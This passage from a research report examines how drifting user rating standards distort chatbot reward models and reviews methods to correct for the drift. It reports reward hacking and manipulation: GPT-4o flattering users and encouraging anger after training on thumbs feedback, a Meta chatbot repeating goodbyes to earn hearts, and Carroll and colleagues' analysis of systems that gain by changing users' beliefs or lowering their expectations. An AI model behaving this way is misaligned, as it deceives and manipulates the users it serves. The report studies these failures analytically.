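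More ratings would only make the wrong answer more precise. If a developer then trains the chatbot to raise the reward model's score, it will write only in style Y, and users will be slightly less satisfied than they would be with X. The developer could easily miss this mistake, because the average rating will rise anyway if users become even more lenient in year 3.

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead. For the main reward model in *CharacterFlywheel*, annotators chose the better of two responses to the same conversation, and training minimised

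$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters. An annotator who has become half a star more generous towards both responses will still choose the same one, so this kind of drift doesn't affect what the reward model learns.

### Have chatbot users changed their standards?

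People who rate language models seem to have become pickier over time, the opposite of the drift among marketplace raters. The most direct evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which studied votes on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this public site write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The study covers about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of fixed model versions that their developers did not alter.

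For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. A "both are bad" vote means that even the better answer fell short of the voter's cut-off, and that cut-off appears to have risen.

The share rose by 1.90 points a month even when the researchers compared each voter only with that voter's own earlier votes, so new voters were not the only cause. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people may use. Newcomers were also stricter the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rise as AI in general improves, so an unchanged model looks worse over time. If so, standards rise slowly, since voters were no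 harsher right after seeing a strong model.

Harder prompts could also explain part of the rise. People may ask more difficult questions once they know what chatbots can do, and following the same voters does not rule this out, because they learn too. The data contain no prompt text, only labels for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty. Adjusting for these labels lowers the trend from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month, and restricting the data to easy English prompts without follow-up questions lowers it to 1.30. The recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so unrecorded ones could explain much more. But the researchers calculate that prompt features would have to explain about twelve times as much as the recorded ones do for the trend to vanish. I think stricter voters account for at least part of the rise, though 1.71 may be too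 high an estimate of their effect.

The choice between the two answers was steadier. Among votes that picked one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had dropped by up to 9 points in 2023, but there were few votes then.

Comparisons can still be unreliable in other settings. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people chose which of two invented patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Separate models fitted to a person's answers in each session agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which would be odd if the changes were just slips. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning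 by considering fewer features of the patients, while others changed more randomly. Choosing between patients is different from judging chatbot answers, but the study shows that a change in what people value can affect comparisons even when a general change in strictness does not.

When users grow stricter, the earlier example reverses, and pooled data favour the old style over the new one. The trend on Chatbot Arena is about 21 percentage points a year. Suppose users reject 15% of old-style answers in the first year and 36% in the second, but only 10% and 31% of new-style answers. If 80% of the old style's ratings come from the first year and 80% of the new style's from the second, the pooled rejection rates are 19.2% for the old style and 26.8% for the new one. A reward model trained to predict whether users find an answer acceptable would steer the chatbot back towards the worse style.

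Chatbot Arena's visitors came to compare models, so they may differ from people who use a chatbot for work or companionship. There still seem to be no comparable measurements of the hearts, thumbs or stars that users give a single chatbot's answers. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes repeated ratings of 52 fixed items in seven surveys, but these record how people's preferences change rather than how they score chatbot answers.

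### Which marketplace causes apply to chatbots?

Reflected cost, the leading explanation for rising scores in the labour market, should hardly matter for chatbots. No worker loses a job over a thumbs-down, and the chatbot cannot complain or leave a bad rating in return. Some people may still feel rude criticising a friendly chatbot, but this is a weaker reason for leniency than the threat to a driver's income. When feedback goes privately to the developer, there is also no equivalent of sellers buying reviews.

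Practice could still make chatbot users more generous, as O'Connor and Cheema found with readers of short stories. But in the Arena votes, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. They may have been more demanding from the start, but the researchers also found that individual voters became harsher over time. Still, Vivino's users became more generous towards wines even though they had no personal tie to the winemakers, so it's possible that chatbot users would become more lenient too.

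Composition effects and changes to the rating form can shift chatbot feedback, just as they can shift marketplace ratings. For example, moving the thumbs-up button or attracting a new group of users can change the feedback even if the chatbot's answers stay the same.

### When most scores are the same

Drift can also make ratings less useful for training by pushing most of them to the highest value. If 60% of strict users give an excellent answer 5 stars and 40% give a good answer 5 stars, it takes about 48 ratings of each answer for the gap to be twice its standard error. If users become so lenient that these figures rise to 99% and 97%, it takes about 390 ratings of each. A reward model trained on the same number of lenient ratings will therefore be noisier, and training the chatbot with it may amplify accidental differences between answers. The chatbot can still learn to avoid very bad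 answers, because these continue to get low scores.

Top-censoring is probably less of a problem today for chatbots than for marketplaces. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and that these users often have extreme opinions. It also uses a set of ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 had labelled based on what users wrote, about 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction.

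Heart ratings cluster at the low end of the scale because users give hearts to hardly any of the responses from Meta's chatbot. Mediocre answers therefore look the same as terrible ones, which may be one reason why Han and colleagues' reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

### Credit for the wrong version

In the example with styles X and Y, someone could discover the mistake by comparing the two styles within each year. That comparison is impossible if a new version of the chatbot replaces the old one for everybody. Suppose version 1 is reserved, version 2 is chatty, and people are equally satisfied with both, but users become 0.2 stars more lenient around the time of the change. All the chatty answers then come from the lenient period, and the reward model learns that chattiness is worth 0.2 stars. The developer therefore makes version 3 even chattier, and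 if leniency keeps growing, its higher ratings will seem to confirm that decision.

On Chatbot Arena, visitors' growing strictness hid the models' progress instead. The average model that visitors were shown in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the earlier month and 20.6% in the later one. Someone who looked only at that share would have concluded that the models had not improved.

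Developers can avoid this error by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version during the same week, since both groups then have the same standards on average. Meta tested each new version of its social chatbots this way for seven days. Total engagement also grew over the nine months after the launch, but *CharacterFlywheel* does not attribute all of that growth to the model updates.

### What happened when developers used live feedback

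Two Meta reports and OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update describe training on live user feedback. All three show that users' reactions partly reward something other than a good answer. None measures whether users' standards changed over time.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay active. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers tested the reward model by using it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but the correlation is high even at the lower end of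 its 95% interval, which runs from about 0.80 to 0.99 by a standard formula.

This result provides little evidence about drift. The live tests compared versions at the same time, so a general change in users' generosity would mostly cancel out. The researchers also checked the model on 5,000 conversations more recent than any in the training data. But their measure depends only on whether responses with hearts tend to score higher than those without, and they chose it partly because the overall share of positive feedback often changes. If users had become twice as likely to give hearts to every kind of response, the measure would have been almost the same.

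They then trained two versions of the chatbot to earn hearts, one with a weight of 0.1 on the new reward and one with 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed the same.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
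| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version with the smaller weight answered one greeting as if the conversation were over. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish or just "ok". Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The reward model had correctly learned that farewells go with hearts, but more farewells do not make a better chatbot. This problem would exist even if no user's standard had drifted.

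*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers also trained models to predict thumbs-up and other reactions, but judged them unsuitable as a direct target for training. Besides users' habit of withholding a thumbs-up from clarifying questions, they give three reasons:

- People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is often thanking or flattering them.

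- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A reward model can predict reactions fairly well just by recognising the use, without judging the response.

- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest response.

The second problem resembles the effect of drift. If reactions differ between years instead of between uses, a reward model can do well by detecting the style of a particular year.

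The failure of version 12 also made the developers cautious. A reward model scored its responses above those of the previous version an unusually high 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from inside the company. In the live test, the number of people who engaged with the chatbot hardly changed, and the amount they engaged fell by 2.9%. From then on, the developers treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning. They kept the thumbs model only to help choose which sample responses to train on.

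One result in this report comes closer to showing drift. The main reward model was trained on annotators' comparisons, which arrived in batches. The version trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in September's batch of ready-made conversations, but only 55.8 to 57.5% in the three later batches. For conversations that the annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, the level of chance.

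The responses that annotators compared were changing as Meta kept releasing new versions of the chatbot, and this seems a more likely explanation than a change in the annotators' standards. A model trained on all the data up to December reached about 74% accuracy on both the September and the December batch of ready-made conversations. If annotators had begun to prefer what they used to reject, it should have been hard for one model to fit both. Meta had also kept its instructions to annotators largely the same. But even when annotators' standards are stable, an old reward model can become unreliable within weeks if the chatbot changes.

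OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it on the 28th because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. The company believes that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal probably made the flattery worse.

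The usual checks had not revealed the problem. In a live test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A test that relies on the same kind of feedback as the training is likely to have the same bias. OpenAI published no figures on how much the thumbs ratings contributed, and did not suggest in its account that users had come to like flattery more.

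### When the system changes its raters

Users' standards can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, but a chatbot that talks to the same people every day may also influence how they rate it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility mathematically. In its model, an AI system's action can change both the situation and the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how the person judges the system. In this report's terms, the action may change either the person's satisfaction or their rating standard.

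In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates them and rates them −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates the same material +100. After three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

The same could happen with leniency. Suppose a chatbot can lower a user's expectations by giving poor answers in the first ten conversations, losing half a star in each. Afterwards the user gives 0.2 stars more for the same answers, so the 5 lost stars take another 25 conversations to recover. A system trained to maximise ratings over 20 conversations would lose 3 stars by doing this, while one trained over 100 would gain 13. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two states of mind and a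 change that cannot be undone. If the long-run average rating can be higher after the change than the best possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing the change.

Making a system plan less far ahead helps only with slow influence. Clickbait gets a click immediately and disappoints people later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to use it. Flattery can also work within a single response. The researchers compare the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to asking people for a verdict after the system has had a chance to persuade them. Such training rewards the system for impressing the rater by any means, including flattery and hiding information.

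Freezing the reward model early does not solve the problem either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developers ask what he wants, the system will keep him believing in them. Retraining the reward model later may not help, because by then Bob will ask for the same things. Frozen ratings can even work against the person who gave them. In another example, a man dreams of becoming a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that follows his original wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he comes to dislike it.

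These invented cases do not show how strongly real chatbots influence their users' standards. Common training methods limit the scope for long-term plans. *CharacterFlywheel*, for example, trained its model on one response at a time. But it also measured engagement over a week when testing new versions, which could favour a version that gradually changes its users, even if nobody trained it to do so.

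OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failed update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. By the reasoning of Carroll and colleagues, this should discourage flattery that people tire of, but it would also reward slower influence that makes them easier to please. The researchers compared eight possible goals for a system whose users can change, including goals based on users' ratings at the time, their original wishes, and how they would have judged without the system. Each goal either rewarded influence that people might object to or was so cautious that in many cases the system could do nothing.

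## How can a learner correct for drift without erasing real change?

Any correction for drift requires an assumption about which changes are real. A developer who wrongly attributes a rise in ratings to leniency will erase an improvement that users noticed, while the opposite mistake will train the chatbot on ratings inflated by leniency.

### Removing the effect of the year

In the earlier example of a chatbot with two styles, style Y averages 0.26 stars higher in the pooled ratings, although users rate style X 0.1 stars higher in each year.

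An obvious remedy is to subtract each year's average rating, 3.98 in the first year and 4.52 in the second, from that year's ratings. That leaves X at +0.02 in the first year and +0.08 in the second, and Y at −0.08 and −0.02. Four fifths of X's ratings come from the first year and four fifths of Y's from the second, so over both years X averages +0.032 and Y −0.032. X is ahead again, but only by 0.064 stars.

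The gap is too small because the yearly averages contain part of the difference between the styles. Most first-year answers were in style X, the better style, which raised that year's average, so subtracting the average removes part of X's advantage. If all first-year answers had been in style X and all second-year answers in style Y, the subtraction would have removed the whole gap.

Fitting style and year together avoids this problem:

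$$r = a + s_{\text{style}} + d_{\text{year}} + \varepsilon$$

A style effect of 0.1 and a year effect of 0.6 reproduce all four averages exactly, so the fitting program recovers the true gap. In effect, it compares X with Y within each year. A reward model can do the same by learning an extra number for each month or year. The developer then leaves this number out when the model scores new answers.

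The method needs enough answers in both styles within the same period. Measuring the gap as precisely as with an even mix takes about 1.6 times as many ratings with the 80:20 mix in the example, less than three times as many with a 90:10 mix, and about 25 times as many with a 99:1 mix. Keeping an old version running for a tenth of users would therefore help a lot. The method also assumes that leniency adds the same amount to every answer's rating, which can't be true near the top of the scale.

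The larger risk is that some of the rise was real. Suppose that 0.3 of the 0.6 stars came from both styles becoming more accurate in the second year, and the other 0.3 came from leniency. By the first year's standard, a second-year answer in style Y is worth 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 stars, which beats the 4.0 of a first-year answer in style X. Subtracting the full 0.6-star year effect puts the newer answer at 3.9, so the developer ranks the two styles correctly but wrongly ranks the newer answer below the older one.

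The correction erases less real change if accuracy also varied within each year. When some first-year answers were already accurate and some second-year answers were not, a reward model that can detect accuracy will reward it separately, and the year effect will absorb only the remaining change in ratings. If every answer improved on the day of a software update, the model cannot separate the effect of the improvement from the effect of the date.

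### Removing the effect of the person

Developers can also correct for differences between users. With *q*(*x*) as the quality of answer *x*, the predicted rating becomes

$$\hat r_u(x,t) = a_u(t) + c_u(t)\,q(x)$$

where $a_u(t)$ is the user's generosity at time *t* and $c_u(t)$ is how widely the user spreads the stars. These are the user bias and the scale factor from the Netflix baseline, applied to answers instead of films. To fix the scale, the developer can require that the offsets average zero and the scale factors average one. For hearts or thumbs, the same expression can go through σ to give a probability.

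User offsets correct for differences in who rates which answers, and a year effect does not. If strict programmers mostly get answers in style X and lenient hobbyists mostly get style Y, comparing the styles' average ratings is unfair to X even within a single month.

Most users leave few ratings, which makes their offsets hard to estimate. Suppose that single ratings scatter by about 0.9 stars around their expected value, and that users' true generosity varies by about 0.4 stars, roughly as on Netflix. The best estimate of a user's offset is then the user's average deviation from the expected ratings, multiplied by about *n*/(*n* + 5), where *n* is the number of ratings. Someone whose ratings average a full star above expectation gets an offset of 0.38 stars after three ratings and 0.98 after 200. Chatbot users who press a button once or twice a year would go almost uncorrected, and estimating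 a separate offset for each user and month would leave even fewer ratings per offset.

An offset can also remove the effect of better service as if it were generous rating. If paying customers use only a better model, their higher ratings look the same as those of easily pleased people. Telling the two apart requires ratings from users who have tried both models.

Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, use a moving offset in a system that writes personalised summaries of product reviews. The system subtracts a running baseline *b* from each new feedback score *f*, which lies between 0 and 1, and then updates the baseline:

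$$b_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,b_t + \rho f_t$$

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and a user who always gave 0.5 starts giving 0.7. At first the system registers feedback 0.2 above normal. This excess falls to about 0.1 after seven rounds and about 0.02 after 22, whether the user has become more lenient or the summaries have become better. This matters little for choosing between summaries, which only requires knowing which ones do better than usual. But the centred scores cannot show whether the service has improved over the years.

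### Comparing answers at one moment

A general shift in leniency does not affect comparisons, as with the choices of Meta's annotators. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, makes this exact. If a user has become more lenient by *d*(*t*), the probability of preferring answer *a* to answer *a′* for prompt *x* stays the same:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,a)+d(t)] - [r(x,a')+d(t)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big)$$

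A developer can therefore pool choices from strict and lenient years, and from strict and lenient people, as long as the same person judged both answers on the same occasion. But if the developer builds pairs afterwards from star ratings, such as a 5-star answer from this year and a 4-star answer from last year, the difference in leniency between the years remains. In the two-style example, such pairs would again favour Y overall.

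A change in scale doesn't cancel out, but it does less harm because it leaves the order of the answers the same. If one answer is 0.5 points better than another, the model predicts that 62% of people will choose it. If everyone starts to spread their scores twice as widely, the gap becomes 1 point and the predicted share rises to 73%.

Changed taste is more serious. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) add a date to the reward, so that the choice depends on $r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)$. Suppose users once preferred short answers by 0.5 points and now prefer long ones by the same amount. The share choosing the short answer falls from 62% to 38%. With equal numbers of old and new comparisons, the pooled share is 50%, and a reward model gives short and long answers the same reward, which was wrong at both times. Son and colleagues note that ordinary methods treat the contradiction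 as random labelling errors.

Comparisons also don't measure the overall level of satisfaction. Adding 10 points to every answer's score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a developer cannot tell whether users have become happier by comparing the scores of two reward models trained on choices from different years.

In everyday use, people normally see only one answer, so they can't compare it with others. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) first use comparisons to train a system that chooses responses, but they have to switch to single ratings once it is in use. From then on, raters' leniency can affect what the system learns.

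### Giving old comparisons less weight

When tastes have changed, a learner can give more weight to recent choices. Son and colleagues do this with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, let *h* measure how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. Their version, non-stationary DPO, minimises

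$$-\sum_{k} \gamma^{\,T-t_k-1}\,\log \sigma(h_k)$$

where *T* is the present, $t_k$ is the time of comparison *k*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The most recent comparisons have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 time steps, and as γ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO.

In one test, researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the comparisons before a certain step, and another labelled the rest. When the switch comes at step 81, only a fifth of the comparisons have the new labels, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 they carry about 65% of the weight. When the switch was late and changed most of the labels, discounting older comparisons predicted current preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO, by up to about 20 percentage points. Discounting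 made little difference when the two reward models disagreed on no more than 70% of the comparisons.

Another test used survey data on global issues to simulate gradual drift, with the preferred answers moving from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting gave an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt did not help noticeably.

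Discounting had no measurable downside when preferences stayed fixed. This is a little surprising, because a weighted average over 100 steps with γ = 0.95 is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 39. With 10,000 comparisons, there may have been enough information left after discounting.

A real developer would find it harder to choose γ. Son and colleagues' proof sets it to $1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$, where *B* limits how far preferences move in total and *d* is the number of features, but nobody knows *B* in advance. In some of their tests, they calculated γ from the step at which preferences changed, which they knew because they had created the change. A change at step 80, for example, gives a γ of about 0.77. But γ did not need to be exact in an artificial test with simple models, where any value from 0.5 to 0.97 gave over 80% accuracy, although low values needed more training steps.

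Giving older ratings less weight is a poor way to correct for growing leniency. If the developer in the two-style example counts first-year ratings at half weight, Y's false lead shrinks only from 0.26 to 0.23 stars. X comes out ahead only when first-year ratings get less than about 5.5% of the weight of second-year ones, which nearly discards four fifths of X's ratings. Including a year effect correctly puts X ahead and uses all the ratings.

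Discounting old feedback is worthwhile when most of it is wrong about the present and there is plenty of recent feedback to replace it. In the tests where discounting helped most, most of the old labels contradicted the new ones. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* found that predictions of Netflix ratings were best without any decay, but in that data the old ratings were mostly still informative.

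Discounting older ratings also assumes that current preferences are the right ones to follow. If a chatbot has gradually made its users fond of flattery, discounting will give more weight to that new taste than to their original one.

### Learning from corrections

A system can keep learning while people use it, instead of reweighting old feedback. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store short notes about what each user likes. An agent can ask a question before it acts, and the user can correct it afterwards.

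An agent that asks questions only when it is unsure can miss a change of preference. If its notes give Coke as a user's favourite drink, it has no reason to ask, even after the user has switched to Sprite. Liang and colleagues prove that if an agent is never unsure, preferences switch at least once, and the agent ignores feedback after its actions, the number of mistakes it makes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. An agent that updates its notes after each mistake makes at most about one mistake per switch.

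They tested this with 40 simulated users for household and office tasks and 20 for online shopping. After the agents had learned each user's preferences, the researchers replaced the profiles with new ones and let the agents adapt. The table shows how often each agent then succeeded on new tasks without further help.

| What the agent could use | Household and office tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
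| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, with questions beforehand | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Memory, with corrections afterwards | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Memory, with both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household and office tasks, outdated notes were worse than no notes. Asking questions beforehand added little once an agent could learn from corrections, although it prevented many early mistakes with new users.

The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right choice, as it does when a user names a new favourite drink. A drop from 5 stars to 4 is much less informative, because the user may want something different or may want the same thing but rate more strictly. An agent that treats every low rating as a change of taste would discard notes that are still correct.

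### Forgetting only what has changed

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy try to limit such losses. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still cares about accuracy, so a system shouldn't have to relearn that. Their method, PEARL, chooses the candidate response *k* with the highest value of

$$\mu_k + w\,\varepsilon_u\,\sigma_k$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the predicted rating, $\sigma_k$ is the system's uncertainty about responses like this one, $\varepsilon_u$ is a running average of its recent errors for this user, and *w* is a fixed weight. The system mostly picks the response with the highest predicted rating when its recent predictions have been good, and tries less familiar responses when they have been bad.

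Each rating normally reduces the uncertainty about similar responses. If the latest error is larger than the user's running average, PEARL adds uncertainty back, but only for responses with similar features. The amount added is proportional to the square of the error, so an error of 0.4 adds four times as much as an error of 0.2.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 cases with four candidate responses and clearly different ratings. To simulate drift, they reversed half the users' ratings after the initial training, so that each of these users' favourite response became their lowest rated. The table gives the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

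| Method | Half the users inverted | No drift |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| Always picks the highest prediction, keeps learning | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| Sliding windows, which drop older data | 0.544–0.560 | – |
| No learning after the initial training | 0.541 | 0.664 |
| Random choice | 0.542 | 0.554 |

When preferences drifted, the system that stopped learning did no better than chance, and sliding windows did only slightly better. PEARL clearly outperformed both, and it lost almost no performance when preferences were stable.

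The advantage may be smaller in practice, because a real system handles each conversation only once. After one pass through the data with half the users inverted, PEARL scored 0.544 and the system that always picked the highest prediction scored 0.541, a difference that could easily be chance. Also after one pass, PEARL was behind with a quarter of users inverted and already well ahead with three quarters inverted.

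The test also doesn't closely match the example of length and accuracy, because inverting all of a person's ratings reverses every part of that person's taste. The drift was partial only because half of the users did not change, so the result is better evidence for forgetting selectively between users than for forgetting one aspect of a user's taste. A user who became stricter could also trigger PEARL's alarm, because all the predictions would be too high. PEARL would then explore other responses even though the user's favourites had not changed.

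Roy and colleagues' review summariser has a similar weakness, despite its running baseline. It divides each user's interest among ten themes found in Amazon beauty reviews. When feedback is above the baseline, it gives more weight to the themes in the summary it has just shown. If a user becomes 0.2 points more lenient while the system is mostly showing sentences about scent, the system will give scent more weight until the baseline catches up, even if the user's interest in it hasn't changed.

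In their drift experiment, Roy and colleagues gradually moved a simulated user's interest from one theme to another. The system followed with a delay, and it recovered better when it chose review sentences partly at random, because a system that always shows the old favourite theme gets little feedback about the others.

They also tested whether learning helped when feedback came from evaluators that did not use the system's own measure of interest. The version that learned received feedback 0.0016 and 0.0047 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one that did not learn with two automatic evaluators, and 0.022 higher with users simulated by a language model. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.049. These evaluators had fixed preferences, so the gains don't measure adaptation to drift. A survey of 61 people, who chose the personalised summary over a generic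 one in 69.9% of comparisons, doesn't measure it either.

Son and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, and Roy and colleagues all created the drift in their experiments themselves. Their results show that the methods can follow large changes in preference. They don't show how often real users change that much, or whether the methods can distinguish new tastes from new rating standards.

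### Splitting a rise with a second measure

A second measure of satisfaction lets a developer remove only the part of a rise in ratings that comes from leniency, much as the comments did in the labour market. Suppose the chatbot writes code, and automatic tests show whether each program works. In the first year, 70% of the programs in style X work. Users give working programs 4.6 stars on average and broken ones 2.6, for an overall average of 4.0. In the second year 85% work, so by the old standard the average should be 0.85 × 4.6 + 0.15 × 2.6 = 4.3. Users actually give 4.6. Of the 0.6-star rise, the developer can attribute 0.3 to better programs and 0.3 to leniency, and subtract only the latter.

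With this smaller correction, a second-year answer in style Y keeps its value of 4.2 and correctly scores higher than a first-year answer in style X. However, the split depends on the tests capturing every real improvement. If users also gave higher ratings because the programs had become easier to read, the developer would count that improvement as leniency.

Where no automatic test exists, a private survey or the user's next message could serve as the second measure, but either may also drift. The developer should also avoid training the chatbot on the second measure, because a chatbot rewarded for passing the tests may learn to write code that passes without doing what the user wanted. The tests would then overstate the improvement.

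Another option is to ask users to rate the same saved answers every year, since a change in those scores cannot come from better answers.

### What the dates cannot separate

Even a perfect statistical model cannot fully explain a steady trend from ratings alone. Ratings may depend on when a person joined, how long they have used the platform, and the current date. People who join later may be easier to please, users may become more generous with practice, and everyone's scores may rise over the years because the answers improve or because customs change. If each effect is a straight line, the expected rating is

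$$r = \text{constant} + \alpha J + \beta H + \kappa D$$

where *J* is the joining date, *H* is the time on the platform and *D* is the current date, all in years. But the current date is always the joining date plus the time on the platform, so *D* = *J* + *H*. Adding any number to α and β and subtracting it from κ leaves every prediction unchanged.

Suppose each user's ratings rise by 0.10 stars a year and, on any given date, users who joined a year earlier rate 0.04 stars higher. The first figure equals β + κ and the second equals β − α. Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, and all the explanations in the table fit equally well.

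| Explanation | Joining a year later (α) | Each year on the platform (β) | Each calendar year (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining date has no effect | 0 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Calendar date has no effect | +0.06 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Time on the platform has no effect | −0.04 | 0 | +0.10 |

If the second explanation is right, a developer who removes a calendar trend of 0.10 stars a year is correcting for a change that didn't happen. More users or more years of ratings would make the figures of 0.10 and 0.04 more precise but not help choose between the explanations. Demographers face the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, birth year and current date.

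Only the straight-line trends are impossible to separate. A sudden jump on the same day for old and new users suggests an effect of the date, while a rise during everyone's first few months that then levels off suggests an effect of experience. The equation also no longer holds if we measure experience by number of ratings instead of years of membership, because people rate at different speeds. But frequent raters may differ from others in ways unrelated to practice.

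Better evidence would come from a randomised waiting list. Suppose a platform admits a random half of this month's applicants now and the rest in a year. The two groups contain the same kinds of people, so if both rate the same answers next year, the difference in their ratings shows the effect of a year on the platform. If the early group rates the answers 0.04 stars higher, β is 0.04, and the other two effects follow from the equations. Collecting a second measure of satisfaction from both groups at the same time would help show whether the early group enjoys the answers more or just rates them more generously.
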